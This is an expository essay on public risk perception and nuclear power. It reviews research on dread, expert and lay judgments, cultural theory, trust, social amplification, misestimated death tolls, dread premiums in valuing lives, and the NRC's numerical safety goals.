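Sjöberg also suspects that dread is more often a result of perceived risk than a cause of it. Someone who decides that reactors are dangerous may then come to dread them. A correlation between dread and perceived risk cannot show which came first, whether it is calculated from group averages or from individual responses.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, found some evidence that dread and perceived risk are distinct. They reanalysed average ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities from one of Slovic's larger surveys. People's own estimates of yearly deaths strongly predicted how risky they considered a hazard, but hardly predicted how much they dreaded it. Newness and voluntariness predicted neither perceived risk nor dread once the analysis included the other characteristics.

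With the other characteristics held constant, hazards with more potential for catastrophe were dreaded more but seen as less risky, and the effect on perceived risk appeared only for technologies. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggested that people may judge technologies differently from other hazards partly because they are wary of things that others, such as corporations, control. They could not test this because the original survey had not asked about trust or blame, so the surveys that made dread famous could not have shown that trust mattered more.

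### How different are the experts?

The usual contrast between experts and the public also depends on very few experts. Wright, Bolger and Rowe report in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* that only one earlier study had tested whether experts judged the size of life-threatening risks more accurately than laypeople. Its mixed group of 15 experts did come closer to the true death rates, but Sjöberg objects that the early studies used professional risk assessors to judge hazards as different as nuclear power, food colouring and mountain climbing, and nobody is an expert on all of these.

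Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social background, which can affect risk ratings. In Norwich, women tended to rate risks higher than men did, and people with low incomes rated them higher than people with high incomes. If most of the nuclear engineers in a study are well-paid men, their low ratings may not be due only to their training.

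James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz found a similar pattern in an American survey in 1994. White men rated hazards as less risky than white women and nonwhite people of either sex did. About 30 per cent of the white men accounted for most of the difference, and these men tended to be richer, more conservative and more trusting of authorities. The researchers thought these men might see less risk because they had more control over technology and gained more from it. This fits the political view well, although other differences between the groups could also explain the result.

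Sjöberg compared the public with experts on particular subjects. Nuclear waste experts rated risks in much the same pattern as the public, but rated those in their own field lower. Nuclear experts considered nuclear power much safer than the public did, but rated radon about the same. Sjöberg thinks experts give lower ratings to the risks they are responsible for. But by nearly all technical estimates, radon kills far more people than reactors do, so an expert who followed only the death tolls could give the same answers.

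Experts may also have held their opinions before they became experts. Sjöberg points out that people who already think nuclear power is safe are more likely to choose a career in it. Among the general public, differences in knowledge explain very little of the variation in perceived risk.

These criticisms weaken the claim that experts in general define risk as yearly deaths, because a handful of experts is too few to support it. There is still the disagreement over nuclear power, whose risk the experts in the 1979 study ranked far lower than the League of Women Voters did.

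### Cultural theory

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered a political explanation in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that people worry about the dangers that help them to defend the kind of society they prefer. Cultural theory, as researchers call this approach, describes societies along two dimensions. "Group" is how far somebody's life depends on belonging to a closely bounded group, and "grid" is how far fixed rules and roles restrict what that person can do. The combinations produce four outlooks:

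| Outlook | Group | Grid | Expected attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | Strong | Strong | Trusts official experts and worries about crime and disorder |
| Egalitarian | Strong | Weak | Distrusts powerful, secretive institutions and worries about the technologies they run |
| Individualist | Weak | Weak | Worries about regulation and other limits on free bargaining |
| Fatalist | Weak | Strong | Thinks that luck decides what happens |

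The theory predicts that a hierarchist and an egalitarian will react differently to the same estimate from a nuclear agency. The hierarchist has reason to accept it because it comes from the proper authority, and the egalitarian has reason to reject it because it comes from a powerful institution.

The Norwich researchers tested 25 predictions about how these outlooks would relate to particular hazards, and 18 were correct. People with more egalitarian views saw more risk in nuclear power and ozone depletion, while people with more individualist views saw less. People with more hierarchist views were more concerned about mugging and terrorism.

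The relationships were weak, however. Cultural outlook explained at most 14 per cent of the differences in risk ratings, and usually much less. Of 260 correlations, 77 were statistically significant, compared with 13 expected by chance, but these tests were not independent because the researchers had asked about risk in five overlapping ways.

The questionnaire was also poor at identifying the four outlooks. Only 14 per cent of respondents scored above the midpoint on exactly one of them, and people who scored high as hierarchists often scored high as individualists too. Some cultural theorists would not expect a questionnaire to work, because they think people change outlook as they move between home, work and other settings. This view makes the theory harder to refute, unless its supporters say in advance which outlook people will have in each setting.

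Sjöberg considers the evidence for cultural theory very thin. Marris and colleagues reply that comparing it with dread is unfair, because asking whether people dread a hazard is almost the same as asking how risky they think it is. None of the questions about cultural outlook mentioned risk, health or technology. This is a good reason to take the cultural correlations seriously even though they are small.

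The Norwich results also suggest that political outlook and dread are hard to separate. People with more egalitarian views gave nuclear power higher scores for dread, involuntariness and harm to future generations. Outlook could also change how people understood the question. When judging the risks of driving, people with individualist views seemed to think mostly of crashes, while those with egalitarian views seemed to think more of pollution and road building, which a count of crash deaths would leave out.

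### Numeracy and polarisation

If people rejected risk estimates mainly because they did not understand them, those who were better with numbers should agree more. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues including Slovic tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). They surveyed 1,540 Americans and measured their scientific knowledge, their ability with numbers and, on two simplified scales, their cultural outlook.

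People who scored higher on the tests of scientific knowledge and numeracy were very slightly less worried about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively. Worry differed much more between cultural groups. Egalitarians who favoured collective action were more worried than hierarchists who favoured individual freedom, and this gap was widest among people with the highest scores. High scorers in both groups saw less risk in nuclear power than low scorers did, but the gap between the groups was again wider among high scorers.

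Kahan and colleagues thought that people use their abilities to defend their group's position. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate or energy policy, but disagreeing with friends and coworkers can hurt that person. The survey could not show that this happened. People who know more science may also know more about what their own side believes.

A later experiment, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), gave some participants invented results for a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seemed to do harm, since 75 per cent of its users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others, but this is easy to miss because 223 is by far the largest number.

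Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. The researchers could make the correct answer favour either side by switching the labels. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it fitted their politics than when it did not. The gap was 25 points among less numerate people.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results, particularly on whether numerate people are more biased. The experiment used a subject Americans had already taken sides on, so it is weaker evidence about a new technology that neither side has adopted as a cause. But it is a reason to doubt that better explanations of a risk estimate would by themselves end a dispute like the one over nuclear power.

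### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic asked 103 students to rate how much each of 45 hypothetical news reports about a nuclear plant would increase or decrease their trust in its management. Bad news generally had a much stronger effect than good news. The main exception was a report that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have the legal power to shut it down. Residents would then have control over the managers and would not have to rely on their word.

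Sjöberg objects that Slovic recorded students' beliefs about trust and did not observe anyone gaining or losing it. The good and bad reports may also have differed in importance. A serious accident is a bigger event than an ordinary year without one, so it could have a larger effect even if people gained and lost trust equally easily.

Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon asked similar questions about genetically modified food in Britain in 2004. Bad news again had more effect on average, but people's reactions depended on whether they already supported the technology. Distrust may therefore be partly a result of opposition as well as a cause.

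Sjöberg also doubts that trust explains much. In most studies, it accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variance in perceived risk. Michael Siegrist found a much stronger relationship in one study, but Sjöberg attributes this to the use of similar attitude questions for risk and trust, since people often answer similar questions in similar ways. By Sjöberg's figures, trust explains only about half as much as the ratings of dread and unfamiliarity that he criticises.

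Two small communities in Sweden voted in local referendums against further studies for a nuclear waste store. In later interviews, some residents said they did not really distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities, but still did not want the waste. Sjöberg suggested that they might doubt science itself. In his later surveys, the belief that science does not have all the answers predicted perceived risk better than distrust of experts or organisations did. Somebody can hold that belief and still think everyone involved is honest and competent.

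### How small accidents can have large effects

Trust and politics may matter more after an accident, when people have to decide what it means. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework to explain why some accidents that do little physical harm cause strong public concern. Scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends all act as what the paper calls amplification stations. Each one selects some of the information about an accident, interprets it and passes it on.

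They expect concern to grow when coverage is heavy, experts disagree in public, and the story is dramatic and calls up powerful images. During the accident at Three Mile Island, for example, there were reports that a hydrogen bubble might explode within two days and blow the top off the reactor. People then respond by protesting, avoiding products or demanding new rules, and these responses have effects of their own. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, worldwide sales of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25 per cent.

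Such responses can create new dangers. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

Public concern can also influence the technical estimates. In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide while Americans were very worried about chemicals in food and water. The agency knew that leaded petrol also released the substance into the air, but it concentrated on food and water, so politicians, journalists and the public heard about the cancer risk from those sources and not from the air.

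The same process can reduce concern. Kasperson and colleagues mention smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious dangers that receive little attention. They also say there is no "true" risk separate from a "distorted" public version. But saying that the public underestimates radon requires an estimate of the harm that does not depend on the public's reaction.

The framework is more useful for tracing past events than for predicting new ones. It can describe any public outcry after an accident as society amplifying the risk, and the absence of one as society reducing it. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet have a complete theory and could not say whether one would ever predict particular public reactions.

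Their most testable idea is the signal event, an accident whose social effect comes from what it suggests about future danger more than from the harm it did. Analysts had often tried to calculate the social cost of an accident from its death toll alone, using a formula such as:

social cost = Nᵃ

Here N is the number of deaths, and a is greater than 1 if one large accident is worse than many small ones. With a = 1.5, an accident that kills 100 people counts as 1,000, while 100 accidents that kill one person each count as 100. But Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, and the formula gives zero when N is zero, whatever the value of a. The accident still led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and more opposition to nuclear power.

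Slovic and colleagues tested the idea by asking 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. Five had familiar causes, such as a bus skidding on ice and killing 27 people. The other five suggested that a whole system might be faulty, such as a partial reactor meltdown that killed one person. The women's ratings of suffering and grief closely followed the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worrying an accident was, and of how much effort should go into preventing another, depended on how much it revealed about future danger and were unrelated to the number of deaths.

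The study was very small, and the accidents also differed in how preventable they were. One of the less informative accidents was a meteorite that hit a stadium and killed 4,000 people. Respondents could have seen little point in spending money to prevent that, however much they cared about the victims.

An official statement about risk can also be a signal. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of regulators who say that a contaminant in drinking water poses a very low risk compared with other risks. The public may conclude that the regulators do not care about the people who will be harmed, so even an accurate estimate could make people trust the regulators less.

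### The psychometric researchers' reply

Slovic and colleagues had already compared average and individual results in the early 1980s, using answers from 95 laypeople. The table shows how strongly perceived risk correlated with other ratings, both across hazards and among different people judging the same hazard:

| Rating | Averages across 30 hazards | Different people, mean for the 30 hazards | Different people, nuclear power only |
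|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Chance that a mishap is fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Wish for less risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Dread alone explained about 46 per cent of the differences among hazards (0.68²), but only about 6 per cent of the differences among people's ratings of nuclear power (0.24²). The researchers called this "modest support" for applying their theory to individuals.

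They expected lower correlations because a careless answer has more influence when it isn't averaged with others, and because some people use the ends of a scale more readily than others do. Agreement among respondents also hides a relationship. If everybody dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some people consider it riskier than others do, even if it is the reason they all consider it risky.

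In a 1982 study, Gerald Gardner and colleagues dealt with this last problem by recruiting people who were likely to disagree. Their 367 respondents included environmentalists, students, car-wash attendants, business people and nuclear engineers. The researchers found many of the same relationships among individuals as earlier studies had found among hazards. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) also concluded that the usual factors explained individual judgments better than researchers had thought.

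Average ratings can help a government learn which technologies are likely to cause public concern. They are little help in explaining why half a town supports a reactor and the other half opposes it. The government may learn more about that split from residents' political outlook or trust. Sjöberg's criticism is therefore strongest against anyone who uses the average results to explain what a particular opponent of nuclear power thinks.

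Slovic and colleagues also connect dread and unfamiliarity with the social effects of accidents. For each of 30 hazards, they asked 78 students how far an accident that killed one or two people would be a warning of worse to come. The answers correlated 0.58 with the dread factor and 0.71 with the unknown factor. Together, the two factors predicted the answers with a correlation of 0.92. These were again averages, but they suggest that people are more likely to see a small accident as a warning when they already dread the technology and think that nobody fully understands it.

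Distrust may also affect how unfamiliar people rate a hazard. In the Norwich focus groups, people said that governments and companies withheld information about risks. Somebody who rates a hazard as poorly known to those exposed may therefore be accusing the people in charge of hiding something. To separate distrust from dread, researchers could attribute the same estimate of a hazard's risk to different institutions, then repeat the test with hazards that people dread more or less.

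## Whether people misjudge death tolls or weigh deaths differently

Those who want to correct the public and those who defend its judgment disagree about how much knowing the facts would change people's views. Accurate figures should bring people closer to the experts if they fear reactors because they misjudge the death toll, but should change little if they know roughly how many people a technology kills and think some deaths are worse than others. Psychologists have studied the first possibility by asking people to estimate death tolls and comparing their answers with official records. Economists have studied the second by asking how much more people would give up to prevent a dreaded death than an ordinary one.

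### Guessing how many people die

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people about 41 causes of death in the United States. In one of their experiments, 74 people who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper estimated how many Americans each cause killed in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the rest that electrocution killed 1,000. These are some of the typical answers (geometric means) from the group that heard about motor vehicles:

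| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |
| All diseases | 1,740,450 | 80,779 |

This group overestimated the death toll of every cause that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated the toll of every cause that killed more. They also thought accidents killed slightly more people than all diseases combined, but diseases actually killed about 15 times as many.

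People slightly underestimated deaths from accidents, so that last result doesn't show an exaggerated fear of them. Nearly all of the error came from diseases, whose toll people underestimated more than twentyfold. The group that heard about electrocution gave similar answers, about 91,000 for accidents and 98,000 for diseases. People also thought homicide killed almost as many as stroke, when stroke killed 11 times as many, but they underestimated both. The largest errors, counted in lives, were about common illnesses that people hardly noticed.

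Guesswork may explain part of the pattern. Someone who has no idea how many people die of botulism or stroke may choose a middling number for each, which will be too high for botulism and too low for stroke. The starting figure also influenced the answers, since people who heard the larger one gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

Lichtenstein and colleagues considered whether people avoid very large and very small numbers. They gave other people a similar task, estimating how often various words appear in English. These people did not understate the differences between common and rare words, so discomfort with extreme numbers cannot be the whole explanation.

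Smallpox killed no Americans and smallpox vaccination killed about 8 a year, but respondents' typical estimates were 88 and 38 deaths. Some respondents may have thought about how likely a smallpox patient is to die instead of how many Americans die of smallpox each year, forgetting that the country had no smallpox patients.

### Did newspapers cause the errors?

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people judge how common a cause of death is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. If so, newspapers would mislead people by reporting some deaths far more than others. The researchers counted the deaths reported in a local paper, the *Eugene Register-Guard*, on 184 days over a year. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed 23 per cent fewer people than suicide, but the paper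 reported 9.6 times as many homicide deaths and gave them 15 times as much space.

Barbara Combs and Slovic repeated the count in 1979 with two newspapers on opposite coasts. Slovic and colleagues recount that the number of deaths the papers reported correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates. When Combs and Slovic held the actual death tolls constant, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.85. Among causes that killed similar numbers of people, respondents tended to give higher estimates for the ones that newspapers reported more. But editors also choose stories that they expect readers to care about, so the public could be influencing the newspapers.

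These results became a standard example of how the media distort people's view of risk. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) tested them again, along with data from similar studies in Germany (2005) and Switzerland (2012). He ranked the causes of death by actual toll, by media coverage and by people's estimates, then checked whether dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, ranked higher than they should.

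The media in the United States, Germany and Switzerland all gave too much attention to dramatic causes of death, but people overestimated those causes only in the American data from 1978. Pachur reported the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The 1978 estimates fitted the hypothesis that drama distorts judgment about 8 times better than the hypothesis that it does not. The German and Swiss estimates each fitted the hypothesis of no distortion nearly 5 times better.

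Pachur's subtitle says that the media are biased but minds are not, which is a somewhat stronger claim than his evidence supports. When he added eight sets of estimates that had no measure of media coverage, for a total of 11, the evidence was inconclusive, and one of his two measures of drama still had a small effect. His use of ranks could also hide errors, because someone who thinks botulism kills 379 people a year when it kills 2 may still put it near the bottom of the list.

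People overestimate many rare causes of death, but it is much less certain that the drama of those deaths or newspaper coverage is the reason. Pachur found that the deaths people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates better than media coverage did. This would help to explain why students underestimated strokes, since few of their friends had died of one. Hakes and Viscusi (2004), in *Dead Reckoning*, describe earlier reanalyses with a similar result, in which estimates depended strongly on how many years of life a cause takes and how much it threatens people of the respondent's own age. Strokes are rare among 20-year-olds, so a student's low estimate would be accurate for that age group.

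Nuclear power was not among the 41 causes, all of which had reliable records. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the same errors might be even larger for hazards without such records, such as nuclear waste, but they did not test this.

### The same question in four forms

Estimates of death rates also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In one experiment, psychologists asked 158 people how deadly 20 health problems were, using a different form of question for each of four groups. All the answers could be converted into deaths per 100,000 people affected. These were the results for influenza:

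| What people had to estimate | Deaths per 100,000 people with influenza |
|---|---|
| Deaths among every 100,000 people who have it | 393 |
| Deaths last year, given that 80 million people had it | 6 |
| Survivors for each person who dies | 26 |
| Survivors, given that 5,000 people die in a year | 511 |
| Official statistics | 6 |

The first two questions are both about deaths, but the first produced an answer 65 times higher. A researcher who used only the first would report that the public greatly overestimates the danger of influenza, even though the public's answer to the second was exactly right. For diabetes, the answers ranged from 7 times too high to 15 times too low. Some of the difference may come from the extra information in two of the questions. Hearing that 80 million people had influenza might make someone think of an ordinary winter illness.

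The order of the 20 problems changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83 for the four groups. People seem to have a fair idea of which dangers are deadlier but only a vague idea of the death tolls. A survey can therefore show fairly reliably that people think one illness is deadlier than another, but its estimate of how much they overestimate a danger may depend mostly on the wording.

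The researchers then ran a second experiment to test whether correct information helps. People guessed the figures for ten of the problems and were then told the true ones. About an hour later, the researchers asked them, without warning, to recall the true figures. Only about one answer in six was exactly right, but among people who had estimated deaths, about two-thirds of the recollections were closer to the truth than the original guesses.

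Warning people about bias helped them less than giving them the figures. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained to one group how publicity and vivid memories could mislead them, then asked them to improve on earlier respondents' answers. This group succeeded 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for a group given no explanation.

This modestly supports the view that information can correct mistakes about death tolls, at least for an hour and on subjects that do not divide people politically. But people may not consider a technology less risky once their mistakes are corrected. In the 1979 study of 30 hazards, laypeople's risk ratings differed even from their own estimates of deaths.

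### Too much confidence on both sides

People were also far too sure of their answers. Slovic and colleagues asked respondents to choose the more common of two causes of death and give the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99 per cent of the time but were right only 73 per cent of the time. At odds of a million to 1 or more, they were right 90 per cent of the time. Nearly a third of respondents gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide.

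A 20-minute lecture on probability helped only a little. Most people were confident enough to bet on the odds they had given, and people that confident have little reason to look up the correct figure. They lost sizeable sums, which the researchers returned.

Experts make similar mistakes when they have to rely on judgment. When engineers estimated the height at which an embankment would fail, none of their ranges included the actual height. After the Teton Dam collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been certain they had solved the problems that arose during construction. About one new dam in 300 failed while its reservoir was first filling, but engineers typically did not calculate a new dam's probability of failure.

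The gap between public and expert estimates therefore measures the public's error well only when the experts have good records. Experts can count stroke deaths from death certificates, but their figure for reactor disasters came from a calculation whose margins of error the Lewis committee considered too narrow. Some of the gap over nuclear power could have been the experts' mistake, although their calculation would have to be wrong by a very large factor for expected deaths from reactors to come anywhere near those from cars.

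### How to measure a dread premium

To find out whether people weigh deaths differently, researchers have to separate people's values from their beliefs about how many will die. Economists try to do this by stating the probabilities in the questions they ask. They can then look for a dread premium, the extra value people place on preventing a dreaded death over an ordinary one.

One method asks people to trade one risk directly against another. Suppose a woman would rather add 10 in 50 million to her yearly risk of dying in a car than add the same amount to her risk of dying in a train crash. The interviewer keeps raising the extra car risk until she has no preference between the two. If this happens at 15 in 50 million, then:

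value of preventing a train death ÷ value of preventing a car death = extra car risk ÷ extra train risk = 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5

Her dread premium for train deaths is 50 per cent. The method needs no prices, so people don't have to value a life in money.

Researchers can also ask people to compare safety programmes. If someone considers a programme that prevents 15 road deaths just as good as one that prevents 10 rail deaths, the premium is again 50 per cent. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002), in *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety*, used such matching questions to compare deaths on British railways, in house fires and in fires in public places with deaths on the roads. They ran one study in late 1998 and another in early 2000, a few months after a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. The second study deliberately included more people who regularly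 travelled by rail.

The second study did not find the large premium for preventing rail deaths that would be expected if dread strongly affected how people value a death. Dread and similar qualities influenced which programmes people preferred, but they affected the trade-offs between deaths much less than British policy already assumed. In some comparisons, people valued preventing a rail death or a death in a public fire less than preventing a road death.

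### Why dread disappeared from the values

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety, commissioned further research to explain this. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) describes a study of 78 people who met in small groups in four British cities. Participants first made trade-offs between risks, seeing only labels such as "cause C" and "cause E" and how likely each was to kill them. They then made the same kind of choices with the causes named. Any change in their answers would show how they felt about the causes themselves.

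The researchers concluded that people clearly dreaded murder, drowning, train accidents and fires in public places, but felt little or no dread of dying as a pedestrian. However, people also worried less about an increase in a risk that was already very small, as it was for trains. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the researchers recommended the same value for every kind of death they studied, £1.38 million in 2004 prices.

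The cancellation may come partly from how people answer such questions. For example, a man might face a yearly risk of death of 40 in 50 million from cars and 1 in 50 million from trains (invented figures). If he tries to keep the two risks level, he may accept another 39 in 50 million on trains rather than another 10 in 50 million on the road. The formula would then value a train death at 10 ÷ 39, or about a quarter of a road death, even if he does not care which way he dies. The researchers discussed this strategy with participants before the exercise. If many people used it, the questions would understate the dread premium for rare accidents such as those at nuclear reactors.

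Another team asked people, as citizens advising the government, to choose which groups of deaths to prevent. The groups differed in size, the victims' ages, how long they suffered before dying, and who was to blame. People gave clear priority to rail passengers over car drivers, but the researchers had described the drivers as responsible for their own deaths and the passengers as blameless. Most of what looked like dread of train crashes was a judgment about blame, since the team's statistical model predicted that people would give a rail death only 1.16 times the weight of a car death if the drivers were also blameless.

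### Cancer and official values

Cancer is the strongest case for a dread premium, and it is also the main way a reactor accident would kill. In the 2007 citizen study, people gave more weight to deaths that followed several years of serious pain. Long illness is a harm in itself and would deserve weight even if nobody feared it, so this preference is not quite the same as dread.

*Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (2016) tries to separate these effects by asking people to trade the risk of cancer against the risk of sudden death on the road. It divides the difference in value between avoiding the two kinds of death into three parts: the illness, the horror of dying from cancer, and the delay before symptoms begin. The nature of the disease and the delay both had significant effects, and illness accounted for most of the effect attributed to the disease.

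Delay reduces the value because people usually care less about a harm in the distant future. Suppose, with invented figures, that illness adds 60 per cent to the value of preventing a death and dread adds 20 per cent. If the cancer appears 20 years later and people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, its value compared with an immediate road death is:

(1 + 0.6 + 0.2) ÷ 1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.8 ÷ 1.8 = 1

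In this case, a person who dreads cancer would pay no more to prevent it than to prevent a crash, so a study that ignores delay could wrongly conclude that people don't especially dread cancer.

If people value preventing a cancer death more than preventing a road death, they may dread cancer, or they may give road deaths unusually little weight. In *Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life*, Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues therefore asked 500 Swedes about two cancers, road accidents, sudden cardiac arrest and ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves. If people gave ALS as much extra weight as cancer, that extra weight would not be specific to cancer.

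In its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive valued preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices and told analysts to double the figure for cancer, to about £2.7 million. The doubling does not separate the effect of dread from that of illness. The regulator's more recent *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives figures for fatal accidents, injuries and ill health at work, and refers readers to separate research for the costs of work-related cancer.

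*Estimated values of avoiding cancer risks by cancer site and population*, a recent paper on the benefits of regulation, reports that agencies elsewhere normally apply the ordinary value of a statistical life to cancer deaths, and that economists still disagree about whether a cancer premium exists. British guidance, in *Managing risks to the public*, supports more research into how the value should vary with the type of risk. Even the ordinary British value was based on a 1997 survey of only 167 people, so a multiple of it can't be very precise.

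### How much of the gap each explanation covers

The Reactor Safety Study gives totals of about 2 expected deaths a year from 100 reactors and 55,791 deaths from motor vehicles. These totals allow a rough test of both explanations. League of Women Voters members still ranked nuclear power as riskier than cars. If they accepted those death tolls and differed from the experts only in how they weighed each death, they would have to weigh one reactor death about as heavily as 28,000 road deaths. The British doubling for cancer would raise the reactors' total only from 2 to 4.

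Errors as large as those people made about other causes would not be enough either. The worst error in the table above was for botulism, where the typical estimate was about 190 times too high. Overestimating reactor deaths by the same factor would give a figure of about 380 a year, or 760 if each death counted double because of dread. Even 760 is less than a seventieth of the toll from motor vehicles.

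Fear of a disaster could add many more expected deaths, because many respondents thought tens of thousands of people would die in a disastrous year. But somebody who ranked hazards strictly by expected deaths could put reactors above cars only if she thought accidents that killed 100,000 people would happen more than once every two years. Hardly anyone can have believed that in the late 1970s, after two decades of commercial reactors without such an accident.

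This comparison is rough because respondents may have ignored the instruction to think about all the people a hazard might kill, or may have thought about how many reactors the country would have later. But the difference is too large to explain by a dread premium and even large errors in estimating expected deaths, so people must have been judging something else. The most likely candidates are the size of the worst accident, regardless of its probability, and concerns such as consent and control that do not depend on the number of deaths.

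That favours the view that the public uses a different standard, but it does not show that the standard is a good one. People may focus on the worst case and give little weight to its probability because they have a considered dislike of catastrophe, or because of the probability neglect that Sunstein described. To find out which, researchers would have to ask people how likely they think a disaster is, give them a figure they believe, and see whether their judgment changes.

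This also helps to explain how people can strongly oppose a technology while placing only a small premium on each death it causes. The reactor study's figures imply that one reactor causes about 0.02 expected deaths a year. At the British value, preventing them would be worth about £27,000 a year, or £53,000 with the doubling for cancer, which is a trivial sum for a power station. Someone who thinks the experts have underestimated the danger a thousandfold would value prevention at £27 million a year without any premium. People who distrust the probabilities can therefore strongly oppose a reactor even if they value each death in the ordinary way.

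People may also answer differently as citizens than as buyers of their own safety. Michael Spackman, a co-author of Chilton and colleagues, argued in a review for the 2007 report that whether a risk is voluntary, whether people can control it and how many it kills at once may matter more to people when they judge public policy than when they think about their own safety. A resident might pay no more to avoid dying in a reactor accident than in a car crash, yet vote against a reactor because nobody asked her town before choosing the site. A survey that measures only what she would pay to reduce her own risk would not record that objection.

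## Whether numbers have won acceptance for nuclear power

If people object to reactors because of the worst possible accident, or because nobody asked their town before building one, a lower estimate of expected deaths should do little to change their minds. Fifty years of regulation, opinion polls and reactor orders fit poorly with the hope, still held by many supporters of nuclear power, that better estimates would persuade the public. They also fit poorly with the conclusion others have drawn, that the public's fears outweighed the estimates and stopped the industry from growing.

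### A limit of one-tenth of one per cent

Before the Reactor Safety Study, American regulators did not state how much risk they were accepting. They required each reactor to withstand a list of "credible" accidents, such as a major pipe rupture or a loss of outside power. Bartel cites a meteor strike as an event they left off the list. After Three Mile Island, two official inquiries urged the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, drafted trial goals in 1980, and the Commission adopted a final policy in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives the history.

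The policy begins with two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. Their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. The Commission then set two numerical limits, each equal to one-tenth of one per cent of a risk that people already face:

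| Kind of death | Yearly risk from other causes | Yearly limit for a nuclear plant | People covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death in an accident | about 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million | Average person within 1 mile |
| Cancer | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 500,000 | Average person within 10 miles |

The first limit, for example, is 0.001 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 2 million, which is 2,500 times the reactor study's estimate of 1 in 5 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the study averaged the risk over everybody within 25 miles, but a reactor could be far more dangerous than Rasmussen's team believed and still meet the goal.

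Both limits apply to individual risk, so they do not cap total expected deaths. Suppose 1,000 people live within 10 miles of one plant and 100,000 within 10 miles of another, and each plant exactly meets the cancer limit. Expected cancer deaths are 0.002 a year near the first plant and 0.2 near the second, but both plants meet the goal equally well.

The advisory committee had wanted to limit total deaths as well, and to give large accidents extra weight. It proposed raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so that an accident killing 1,000 people at once would count as about 4,000 deaths. It also suggested spending up to $5 million to prevent an early death but only $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer. British practice later did the reverse and doubled the value for cancer. The Commission adopted none of the committee's weights.

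The commissioners predicted that the limits were low enough that people near a plant "would have no special concern due to the plant's proximity". The surveys of perceived risk gave little reason to expect this. The commissioners also recognised that a severe accident could "erode public confidence" apart from any harm to health, and promised to keep working to prevent one.

### How regulators used the goals

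The policy statement "was not a regulation", as NRC staff later wrote, and a plant did not have to meet the goals to get a licence. The NRC used them mainly to decide which safety improvements to require at existing plants. If an improvement went beyond what the law already required, staff first estimated how much it would reduce the chance of serious damage to the reactor core. If the reduction was large enough, they compared its cost with its benefit.

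The staff rarely calculated deaths for this purpose, because the result depends on the weather, the evacuation and where people live. They used two simpler targets instead. Serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactivity before people could evacuate less than once in 100,000 years.

The first target looks less impressive for a whole industry than for one plant. If every reactor only just met it, serious core damage would occur on average once a century among 100 reactors, and once every 25 years among the world's 400 or so. Such an accident may turn people against nuclear power even if it kills nobody, as Three Mile Island did.

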